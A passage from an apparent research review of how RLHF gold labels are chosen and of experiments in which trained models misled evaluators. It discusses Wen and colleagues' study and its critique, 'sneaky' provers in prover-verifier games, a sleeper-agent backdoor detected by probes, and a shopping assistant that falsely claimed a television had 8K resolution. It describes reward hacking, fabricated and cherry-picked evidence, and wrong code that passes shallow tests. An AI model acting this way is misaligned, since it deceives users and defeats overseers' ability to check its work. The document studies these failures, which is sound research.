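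Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their testbed differs from reality in consistency, since models' verdicts vary less than human preferences. That difference concerns random error. Elsewhere they equate the gold reward with actual human objectives. For a more realistic test, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, compare answers in place of a person, and they call the results human evaluation.

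Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as their gold standard to label up to 300,000 pairs. They call this a "real-world annotation setup" and leave tests with human preferences to future work. They found that the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, roughly as the square root of its logarithm. Any shared error in the labels would count towards that gain.

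Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the caveat in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They studied language models that write short stories. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as better. On other pairs of human-written stories, the gold model agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They point out that this agreement doesn't establish whether the gold model reliably judges stories written by an optimised model, and that their results show optimisation towards a learned reference rather than towards human approval.

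They also tested how far their main result depended on the gold model, which had usually rated story writers higher when they were trained with smaller reward models that gave only a verdict than with ones that reasoned first. A different and larger judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups and preferred the verdict-only group's story in 42, which is too close to half to confirm the result. Raychev and colleagues hypothesize, but have not tested, that the gold model, which also gives only a verdict, may share preferences with the verdict-only reward models, and that it did not learn these preferences from Reddit. If they are right, two models can share an error just as two people can, and scoring one against the other will hide it.

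Papers that cite the original experiment often weaken its caveats. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) summarises it as showing a growing gap between proxy and true reward, although Gao and colleagues measured a gap between proxy and gold scores. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful, and notes that a gold model stood in for human labels and that this weakens conclusions about deployed systems. Using real labellers would remove that weakness, but not the gap between labels and intent.

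### Simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, replaced human annotators with language models so that researchers could develop training methods cheaply in simulation before using real human feedback. They created 13 simulated annotators by prompting GPT-4 and other models in different ways. For comparison, they hired crowdworkers, keeping the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the team's own annotations more than 70% of the time.

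The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, almost as often as another crowdworker did (66%). They also ranked eleven models and training methods in nearly the same order as the crowdworkers. This is good evidence that they can replace crowdworkers in such comparisons. But agreement with people is a better criterion for choosing a simulator of annotators than for choosing a source of truth, because it penalises a judge for rejecting persuasive wrong answers that people accept.

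In the tests with crowdworkers, answers improved at first and then got worse as optimisation continued. The simulated annotators reproduced this pattern when the researchers flipped 25% of their training verdicts at random. A single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as the simulated annotators did. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent verdicts produce a worse reward model, and in their tests random flips alone seemed enough to cause overoptimisation. But in the GPT-4 condition, the same prompt supplied both the training comparisons and the final scores. The lack of a decline suggests that the reward model had learned GPT-4's verdicts well, but does not show whether those verdicts were right.

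The crowdworkers and the simulated annotators also shared a preference for longer answers. Best-of-n selection with n = 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Crowdworkers even rated a small 7-billion-parameter model slightly above ChatGPT, with win rates of 55% and 53% against the same reference model. Dubois and colleagues rejected this verdict because of what they already knew about the two models, and thought it probably arose because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short. They list the crowdworkers' apparent bias towards length among the study's limitations, and so come closer to Gao and colleagues' main caveat than most later papers do.

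### Four kinds of gold label

The gold labels in this literature come from four kinds of source:

| Source of the gold label | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it cannot expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model of crowd preferences | The InstructGPT reward model used by Gao and colleagues | A proxy's failures to predict the gold model, such as overrating long answers that the gold model scores low | Mistakes the labellers shared, and the gold model's own mistakes in imitating them |
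| Language model as judge | The simulated annotators of Dubois and colleagues | A proxy's failures to predict the judge, and human mistakes that the judge does not make | Biases the judge shares with people or with the proxy, such as a preference for length |
| Untimed or expert human panel | The readers without a time limit who wrote the answer key for Wen, Zhong and colleagues | Mistakes due to haste or lack of knowledge | Mistakes the panel shares with ordinary evaluators |
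| Automatic check | The prepared tests in the programming task of Wen, Zhong and colleagues | Wrong answers that fail the check, however persuasive they are | Faults the check does not cover |

A language model used as a judge is the hardest of these to classify, because its errors only partly overlap with people's. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that such judges are biased by the order and length of the answers and favour their own output. Some have rewarded answers consisting only of punctuation, which a human reader would reject. A judge may also catch a factual mistake that a hurried person would miss. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because some of these errors are shared across model families.

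Automatic checks need a task with a checkable answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a small number of gold scores to tune a defence against the exploitation of flawed rewards. It notes that researchers usually can't query the gold reward freely, and suggests that a set of reference answers could be used instead for mathematics problems.

### The case for human-derived labels

The practical argument for human-derived gold labels is strong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the largest best-of-n test used 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating these 12.5 million answers and scoring them with both the proxy and the gold model took about 700 hours of processor time. A person who judged one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to judge them all. Dubois and colleagues put the cost of 1,000 human comparisons at $300.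 At that rate, the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used would have cost $90,000, not including any evaluation of optimised answers.

Human-derived labels also isolate the fitting error. When a score based on independent truth falls during training, the cause may be that the reward model predicts human judgements badly or that those judgements are wrong, and these problems need different remedies. A gold model that supplies both the labels and the final score rules out the second cause, so researchers are right to use such a testbed to test whether an ensemble reduces fitting error. Gao and colleagues found that optimising an imperfect copy of a standard can eventually lower the score on that standard, and this finding doesn't depend on the contractors being right.

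The peak of the gold score is the best point to stop training only if the gold score is what developers care about. If the shared error is growing, the gold score can still be rising after the true reward has started to fall.

For some tasks, human judgement may be the target. There is no fact about which of two short stories is better, so if the goal is to please readers, their verdict is the true reward and b is zero by definition. How researchers collect those verdicts still matters. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, a story-writing model reached a high gold score although 94% of its sampled stories began with the same line. A reader who sees one pair of stories at a time might not mind the line, but would probably tire of it by the tenth story.

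Many testbeds also mix matters of taste with matters of fact. The 805 instructions that Dubois and colleagues used to test their models include a request for toys that encourage imaginative play and a question about whether two ways of representing sound are the same. People's preferences may be all there is to measure for the toys, but the question about sound has a right answer, and a crowdworker who doesn't know it may choose the longer reply. The win rate averages over both kinds of instruction, so it could rise because of better suggestions, more correct answers or more persuasive wrong ones.

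## The experiment in which trained models fooled more evaluators, and its re-examination

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with definite answers, reading and programming, so they could compare people's verdicts with the true reward. They presented the study in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The study became the best-known evidence that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at misleading people. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code could explain much of the result. ICLR included their critique in its 2026 blog posts.

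### Two tasks and three training rewards

One task was reading comprehension, using multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, so a guess would be right half the time. Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, had to choose an option and argue for it. They first taught it the format with 531 examples.

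The other task was programming. The problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and the model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which had first learned from 2,148 example solutions.

The researchers then optimised the models against three training rewards, two for reading and one for programming. For reading, one reward came from a task-specific reward model trained to imitate the verdicts of people in an earlier study, who had judged arguments about QuALITY questions without a time limit. The other came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, defined as those that the untrained model's programs passed most often.

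### Evaluators who had reasons to be careful

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, the researchers kept 10 of 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Some of those removed appeared to paste in ChatGPT's verdicts or wrote careless tests. The remaining students had ten minutes per program. No evaluator knew which version of a model had produced an output, and none judged the same question twice.

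Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. On programs, a correct verdict paid $9 and an incorrect one $1 if the evaluator declared full confidence, or $4 and $2 at 75% confidence. Under this scheme, an evaluator who wants to earn the most should declare full confidence whenever a verdict has more than a one-in-six chance of being right. Wen and colleagues chose it to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability. They counted a verdict as approval only if the confidence was above 50%, so an unsure evaluator counted as rejecting the output.

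Each comparison used 250 questions. Both versions of the model were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the other 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts so that approval, correctness and error rates reflected how common each kind of question was. The false positive rate uses only questions that both versions got wrong, so it is based on about 100 questions per comparison.

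### More approval and hardly any more correct answers

| Measure | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | up 9.4 points | up 6.0 points | up 14.3 points |
| Correctness | about 52% before, about 50% after | almost unchanged | almost unchanged, from about 35% |
| Evaluation error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
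| False positive rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues write that correctness "barely increases" and show the values only in a chart. The approximate percentages in the table come from Chandna and colleagues, who compared their own runs with that chart.

The table also shows which mistakes became more common. An evaluator can err by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. The error rate is the sum of these two shares, and the approval rate exceeds correctness by the difference between them. If correctness doesn't change,

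rise in wrong outputs approved = (rise in error rate + rise in approval rate) / 2

For programming, this gives about 14 points, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. For reading, it gives about 8 points with the general reward model and about 11 with the task-specific one. In the task-specific case, however, the error rate rose by nearly 16 points, so the other 5 or so must come from evaluators rejecting more right answers. Their final error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing on questions with two options. Some of those errors may have been doubt rather than false belief, because an evaluator who was unsure about a right answer was counted as wrong.

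Each false positive rate was based on about 100 questions, so chance would typically shift the difference between two rates by about 7 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are much larger, although this rough calculation ignores that the same people judged many outputs. Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions. The error rate was higher after training for 76% of evaluators with the general reward model, 71% with the task-specific one and 90% in programming. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators.

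Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase. Evaluators on the reading task used their full three minutes on both versions, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the experiment did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it doesn't show how many of these errors an expert with several hours would have avoided.

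### How the wrong outputs persuaded people

Before training, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. In one case, it argued at length for one option and then chose the other, and the evaluator rejected the answer because the argument supported both. After training, it argued consistently for the same wrong option, and the evaluator accepted it. The trained model's logical errors were also subtler.

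Both the earlier and the trained version of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more relevant and convincing. The trained version was also better at choosing real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder to catch than inventions because an evaluator who checks the passage will find them there. One question was whether the rulers of Earth in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens. Both versions wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. The evaluator of the earlier version noticed that its quotation did not rule out robots, but the evaluator of the trained version thought it had provided the evidence needed.

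In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the earlier version's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The model had never seen these tests during training, but its training reward also relied on simple tests. A program that handled easy inputs and failed on hard ones therefore earned the reward and passed the evaluators' tests.

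The trained programs were also harder to read. They contained fewer helper functions, which are separately named pieces of a program, and more branching paths. One problem asked whether a list of ones and minus ones could be rearranged so that a given stretch added up to zero. The earlier version put its faulty rule in a function called "check", where the evaluator could easily see the mistake. The trained version used nested loops and no helper functions, so its evaluator resorted to writing tests. The program passed all of these but only 26.8% of the prepared tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

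Evaluators often looked first for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, so one of the evaluators' quickest checks caught fewer wrong programs.

Wen and colleagues call the overall effect unintended sophistry, meaning that a model becomes more convincing when it is wrong although nobody designed the training to produce this. They contrast it with intended sophistry, where researchers tell a model to mislead people or train it on examples of bad behaviour. One such model is a "sleeper agent", which other researchers trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, had scored 99.3% at detecting the sleeper agent's flawed programs, where guessing would score 50%. On the programs from the RLHF-trained model, a similar probe did little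 better than guessing. This may be because the sleeper agent's internal activity reflects the trigger, whereas a model that has simply failed to solve a problem may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

### Training on the truth instead

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced the flawed training reward with the true reward. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing every prepared test. People then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

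Correctness rose this time, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than under the flawed rewards. The large increase in false positives therefore depended on what the training rewarded, not on optimisation itself.

On the reading task, training did not reward the model for explaining itself well, so its arguments remained unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Kirchner and colleagues (2024) similarly found that training only for correct answers made a model's solutions harder for people to check. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

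### The same study with approval as the gold label

Suppose the researchers had had no answer key and no prepared tests, and had used their evaluators' approval as the gold label. They would have drawn the opposite conclusions about which training worked:

| Training reward | Result by human approval | Result by true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reward model, reading | gain of 9.4 points | almost no change |
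| Task-specific reward model, reading | gain of 6.0 points | almost no change |
| Two simplest tests, programming | gain of 14.3 points | almost no change |
| True reward, either task | slight gain or a loss | gain |

If the evaluators' verdicts had also served as the gold labels, the three flawed rewards would have looked successful, and training on the truth would have looked nearly useless. The evaluation error rate and the false positive rate would both have been zero by definition, because each verdict would have been compared with itself.

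Using a second group of evaluators as the gold standard would not have helped much. On programs, the verdicts of different evaluators had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with the true reward. If their errors had been independent once the truth was fixed, the correlation between two evaluators would have been the product of their correlations with the truth:

0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24

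The excess over 0.24 comes from whatever else influenced the evaluators in the same direction, such as passing a few easy tests. Averaging the verdicts of more evaluators like these would raise the correlation with the truth to at most 0.49 / √0.63, or about 0.62. If their errors were independent, the correlation would approach 1.

The training reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the agreement between two people. Wen and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that their automatic score was a realistic stand-in for human judgement. If the gold labels had come from human judgement, the same figure would suggest that the training reward could hardly be improved. Its fitting error was small, but it overrated programs that work on simple inputs, as the evaluators did.

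### What the critics found in the code

Fluri began the re-examination in 2024 as an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The plan was to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced its main training result, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The pre-RLHF checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which the original team had not known.

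A model that always picks the same letter will be correct about half the time. Its arguments can still become more persuasive even though its accuracy can't improve. This led Chandna and colleagues to investigate why the model was not learning to answer, and they found two problems.

First, the training code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not nearly this much. The critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question unambiguously. GPT-4o answered no in about 86 to 88% of cases. Some of these passages may still have made one option more likely, but Llama 2 usually had to choose without the information it needed.

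The second problem was that neither reward model had access to any of the passage when scoring an argument. The task-specific one was also trained without the passages. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and can reward only the kinds of answer and argument that tend to receive approval.

The language model usually couldn't produce the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so making answers more persuasive was almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

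### The repaired run and the ablation

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. This required a model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B. They also asked the model to reason before giving its answer rather than afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy on the reading task rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

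Because several things had changed at once, they ran an ablation, an experiment that undoes some changes to see which ones matter. They kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model:

| Run | Language model | What the language model read | What the reward model read | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Llama 2 | opening of the passage | no passage | about 52% to about 50% |
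| Repaired | Llama 3.1 | full passage | full passage | 49% to 72% |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | opening of the passage | no passage | little better than chance |

Accuracy rose substantially only when the passages were restored, so most of the gain came from them rather than from the newer model. This is strong evidence that the original model failed to become more accurate because of its training setup, not because RLHF can't improve accuracy on such questions.

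The ablation gives weaker support to another of the critics' conclusions, that the reward hacking in the original simulation was entirely due to the two information problems. By reward hacking they mean that training reward rose while accuracy fell. In the ablation both problems were present again but accuracy no longer fell, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop the decline. Chandna and colleagues did not test these two changes separately, and argue that either explanation would show that the original result is fragile.

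Unintended sophistry also does not require accuracy to fall. If accuracy stays near chance while arguments become more convincing, people will approve more wrong answers. The critics ran no human evaluation, so neither the ablation nor the repaired run shows whether people found the remaining wrong answers more convincing than before. Chandna and colleagues reply, as Wen and colleagues also argue, that a model generally has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people. But a model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time.

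Suppose the false positive rate in the repaired run had risen as it did in the original, from 46.7% to 70.2%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%. People would then have accepted wrong answers in about 20% of all cases, down from about 24%, even though each remaining error would have been much harder to catch.

The repaired reward model also had an advantage besides access to the passage. Its new instructions distinguished quotations that matched the story exactly from those that did not, and told it not to trust the second kind. This check doesn't depend on how convincing an argument seems, and a hurried rater wouldn't normally have it. The repaired run therefore shows that RLHF can work well when the reward model can check evidence, which many human raters are less able to do.

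The critics reran only one of the three settings. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they could do only one run at a time. They expect the task-specific reward model to have the same problems, because it also lacked the passage, but they did not train a repaired version.

### The programming result

The programming task had milder problems of the same kind. The experiment's code cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected roughly 30 to 35% of them, and limited the model's programs to the same length. A model that reads only part of a problem may miss a condition its program has to meet. The output limit may also have encouraged dense programs, since longer ones risked being cut off and failing. This would be another explanation for the missing helper functions.

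About two thirds of the problems were not truncated, however, and the training reward came from running the program on real tests, so there was no reward model that lacked information. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of the effect here, but they did not retrain the programming model. An easy first step would be to compare the false positive rates for problems that fitted within the limit and those that did not, which neither team reports doing.

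The programming result has a different weakness as evidence about ordinary RLHF. A developer who has 34 tests for a problem would normally reward programs for passing all of them, and doing so increased correctness in the control experiment. The two-test reward instead imitates a human evaluator, so the result is most relevant where no thorough set of tests exists and people judge programs by trying a few examples.

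### Whether the original paper disclosed its choices

Chandna and colleagues write that the missing passages and the truncation "are not actually mentioned anywhere in the paper", which they take as a sign that these were mistakes rather than design choices. The quoted claim is slightly too strong, because a careful reader could have noticed the missing passages from an appendix table in Wen and colleagues. The table lists what went into each stage of training, and its entry for the task-specific reward model includes the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument, but no passage.

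But the table is a poor disclosure, because it also omits the passage from the language model's input, even though the code gave that model the start of the passage. Readers could reasonably have assumed that both omissions were for brevity. Wen and colleagues never give the 482-token limit or discuss what a reward model could learn without the passage. They describe the pipeline as standard and its practices as innocuous, and contrast their work with an earlier study whose rewards were designed to be hacked.

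### The original team's reply

Wen and colleagues responded in a statement that the critics published with another version of their post. They say the reward models were flawed by design, because the experiment was meant to simulate flawed supervision. In their view, this doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and the evaluators it fooled differed considerably from the reward model it was trained against. They add that intentionality is a spectrum and people may disagree about where to draw the line.

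They argue that the setup is realistic because a person with little time can't check an argument against a long article, so a reward model without the article reasonably imitates such a person. Earlier experiments on QuALITY had also given judges less information than the models they were judging. They also say that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

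The argument about hurried raters is partly right, because people who rate chatbot answers often don't open the sources, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to give higher scores to answers that appear to have evidence. But the evaluators in this experiment had three minutes with the passage and could search it for a quotation. The reward model had nothing to search, so its scores were less reliable than the judgements of the people it was supposed to represent. The judges in the earlier experiment that Wen and colleagues cite also had help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine.

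Truncation is harder to defend as a simulation of flawed supervision, because it limited the information available to the language model rather than to its judges. The most realistic counterpart is a deployed chatbot that can't answer a question and can win approval only by bluffing. Chatbots do face such questions, but a developer would not normally choose training data in which more than four fifths of the questions are like this.

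### Which conclusions survive

The critics' findings concern how the models came to write their arguments and don't undermine the human evaluation. The evaluators saw the passages, didn't know which version they were judging and earned more when they were right, but in all three settings they accepted wrong outputs more often after the models were trained. This happened even though the reward models had learned from other people's judgements and the programming reward involved no people.

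The cause is much less certain. Wen and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary RLHF, but their reading experiments combined RLHF with missing information, and no run with human evaluators separates the two. Part of the increase might also come from better writing in general. The earlier version of the reading model contradicted itself, and any training that made its arguments coherent would have made its wrong answers harder to reject. Training on the true reward doesn't settle this, because it didn't reward the reading model for improving its arguments.

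Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, propose standards that make the remaining gap easier to describe. Fluri is one of the supervising authors, so the proposal isn't independent of the critique. The standards distinguish three kinds of evidence. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does in a given setting, functional evidence shows that the behaviour affects something else, and causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. If the claimed effect is that people are misled, functional evidence will typically require tests on people. Causal evidence requires experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

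By these standards, Wen and colleagues' human evaluation is good functional evidence. Its results also fit a definition of deception that Gupta and colleagues suggest using instead of speculating about a model's intentions: systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. The control with the true reward is causal evidence that the training reward matters, but it doesn't show whether the flaw responsible was a weakness shared with human judges or the absence of the passage. The critics changed the suspected cause directly, but they measured only accuracy and the training reward, not whether human evaluators were fooled.

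An experiment that combined the two would train models with and without the full passage, separately vary whether the reward model could read it, and have people judge the results. It would also need more questions than the original. If the final model answers 72% of the questions correctly, at most 28% can be wrong both before and after training, so getting 100 such questions would take at least 357.

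Nobody appears to have published such a study by December 2026. The closest later result is *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared an AI assistant before and after RLHF. The share of responses with the evaluators' top rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) all became more frequent. This supports the idea that training for approval can encourage misleading language outside the pipeline that Chandna and colleagues criticised. But the study counted misleading phrases and did not test whether people accept more wrong answers, so it does not replicate the false positive result.

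Chandna and colleagues consider it clear, in theory and from deployed systems, that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The deployed cases involve feedback from users, who often judge an answer by how it serves or pleases them, whereas Wen and colleagues aimed to study feedback from hired annotators. Chandna and colleagues object that this experiment gives little evidence of how strong the incentive is when annotators supply the ratings and the training code gives the model a fair chance to be right.

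## Other experiments that trained models and tested what people could check

Wen and colleagues mostly trained their models to win approval. Other researchers have rewarded models for giving right answers, convincing a weaker model, satisfying customers or changing people's political opinions. Most of these experiments also measured success by something other than the judges' verdicts, such as an answer key or a record of what a customer bought.

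### Rewarding only the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school mathematics. The starting model had already been trained on various mathematical texts, including proofs written by people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the known one. A program checked the answers and nobody rated the explanations, so a convincing or readable explanation earned no extra reward.

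As training continued, the model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer. It began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its text was mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then measured legibility, meaning how reliably a person can tell from an output whether it is correct. They hired 75 contractors, gave them 45 seconds per solution and told them not to use calculators or scratch paper. The contractors made 15,983 judgements of solutions from several models, including the starting model and two later stages of this training. The researchers excluded about a third of the problems, those on which a model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. They also excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so guessing would have been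 right half the time regardless of the model's accuracy.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors reliably distinguished right from wrong solutions by the starting model. With the trained model's solutions, they were slower and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most where checking matters most, on problems that the model often got wrong.

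Evaluators can therefore fail even when nothing in the training rewards persuasion. But this may be a different failure from the one Wen and colleagues found. The instructions told contractors who ran out of time to make their best guess, and guesses that favour neither answer add random error, which a majority vote would reduce. Kirchner and colleagues report how often contractors were right, but not whether they leaned towards approval or misjudged the same solutions, so their result shows that judgements became less informative but doesn't establish a shared error.

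Some of the additional errors may also come from how the researchers defined a correct solution. They asked contractors to judge the whole solution, but the answer key covered only the final answer. A contractor who rejected a garbled argument that reached the right answer would be marked wrong, and the trained model wrote many such arguments.

### Rewarding answers that a weaker model can check

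Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore legibility with a game between two models. A "prover" wrote solutions, and a much smaller "verifier", built with about a thousandth of the computation, scored how likely each one was to be correct. The researchers told the prover to play either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. It earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but they had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role.

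In the version that worked best, v is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

reward = v, if v is above 0 and the answer fits the role

reward = −v, if v is above 0 and the answer does not fit the role

reward = −1, if v is 0 or below

A correct solution that scores 2 points above average earns 2 in the helpful role and −2 in the sneaky role. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1 even in the helpful role, so the prover has to get the answer right and explain it well.

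Training runs in rounds. After each round, the researchers add the prover's latest solutions, labelled right or wrong from the answer key, to the verifier's training data. The verifier learns to reject the sneaky prover's tricks, and in the next round the prover has to find others. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so her father is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then calculated correctly and reached 75, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

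Contractors with the same 45-second limit judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems. People took no part in the training, so making solutions easier for a small model to check had also made them easier for people to check.

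The method produces a less accurate model than rewarding correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model rewarded only for correctness.

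The evidence that sneaky solutions also fool people is much weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report in their abstract that people became less accurate at judging these solutions as training went on, but they warn elsewhere in the paper that this result comes from a potentially flawed pilot. Only ten contractors took part. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could have made them less accurate in later rounds even if the solutions were no harder to judge, and practice could have hidden part of a real effect. Showing the rounds in random order, as the main study did with its models, would have avoided both problems.

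The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the prover scored well but wrote solutions with poor legibility. When the verifier was ten times smaller than the one in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. In both cases, Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have helped.

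In a variant closer to ordinary RLHF, the researchers rewarded the prover for the verifier's score, whether or not the answer was right. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier had learned from the answer key rather than from people's opinions, so fitting error caused this collapse. Retraining the verifier on the prover's right and wrong solutions generally delayed the next collapse. It did not clearly make solutions easier for people to judge, but that finding also comes from the pilot.

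Every round of the game requires known answers. If people supplied the labels and mistook a wrong solution for a right one, the verifier would train on that mistake, and the helpful prover would earn reward for writing similar solutions. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers will stay legible on others, but they tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

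### Separating the solver from the explainer

The legibility tax may arise because the same written steps must help the model reach the answer and let a person check it. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite those solutions for readers.

Kim and Lee tested this idea with small, older models. A "solver", based on Llama-2-7B, trained only for correct answers. A "translator", based on the same model, then learned to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, while keeping the same final answer. A sneaky version of the translator tried to make wrong answers convincing. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was:

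| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator gave the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee caution that combining the two goals may not be the only reason the single prover did so badly, since it also couldn't reason before writing its proof.

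The researchers did not test legibility on people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a clear layout can also make a wrong answer look better. About 43% of the solver's answers were wrong, and the translator almost always kept them. During training, the researchers used an answer key to penalise convincing translations of wrong solutions. The translator has no answer key in use, and we don't know whether people would spot the errors in its tidier text.

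### Ratings before and after the outcome

People often find out whether a chatbot's answer was good only later, when they act on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose customers could rate it before or after finding out what they had bought. Only the assistant could read a table of the features of three products. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and often also wanted the lowest price.

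The researchers calculated a true utility for each purchase from the table:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product does not meet the requirement
- the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, if it does

In one case, two televisions had 8K resolution. Buying the one that cost $1,438 had a utility of 1, and buying the one that cost $1,860 had a utility of about 0.77. The table did not give the resolution of a third television, which cost $1,010. An assistant trained on ratings given before the outcome told the customer that the third television also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

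No people supplied ratings for the training. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, made the purchases and chose between pairs of conversations. In one condition it chose straight after the conversations, as in ordinary RLHF. In the other, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

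| When the simulated customers gave feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

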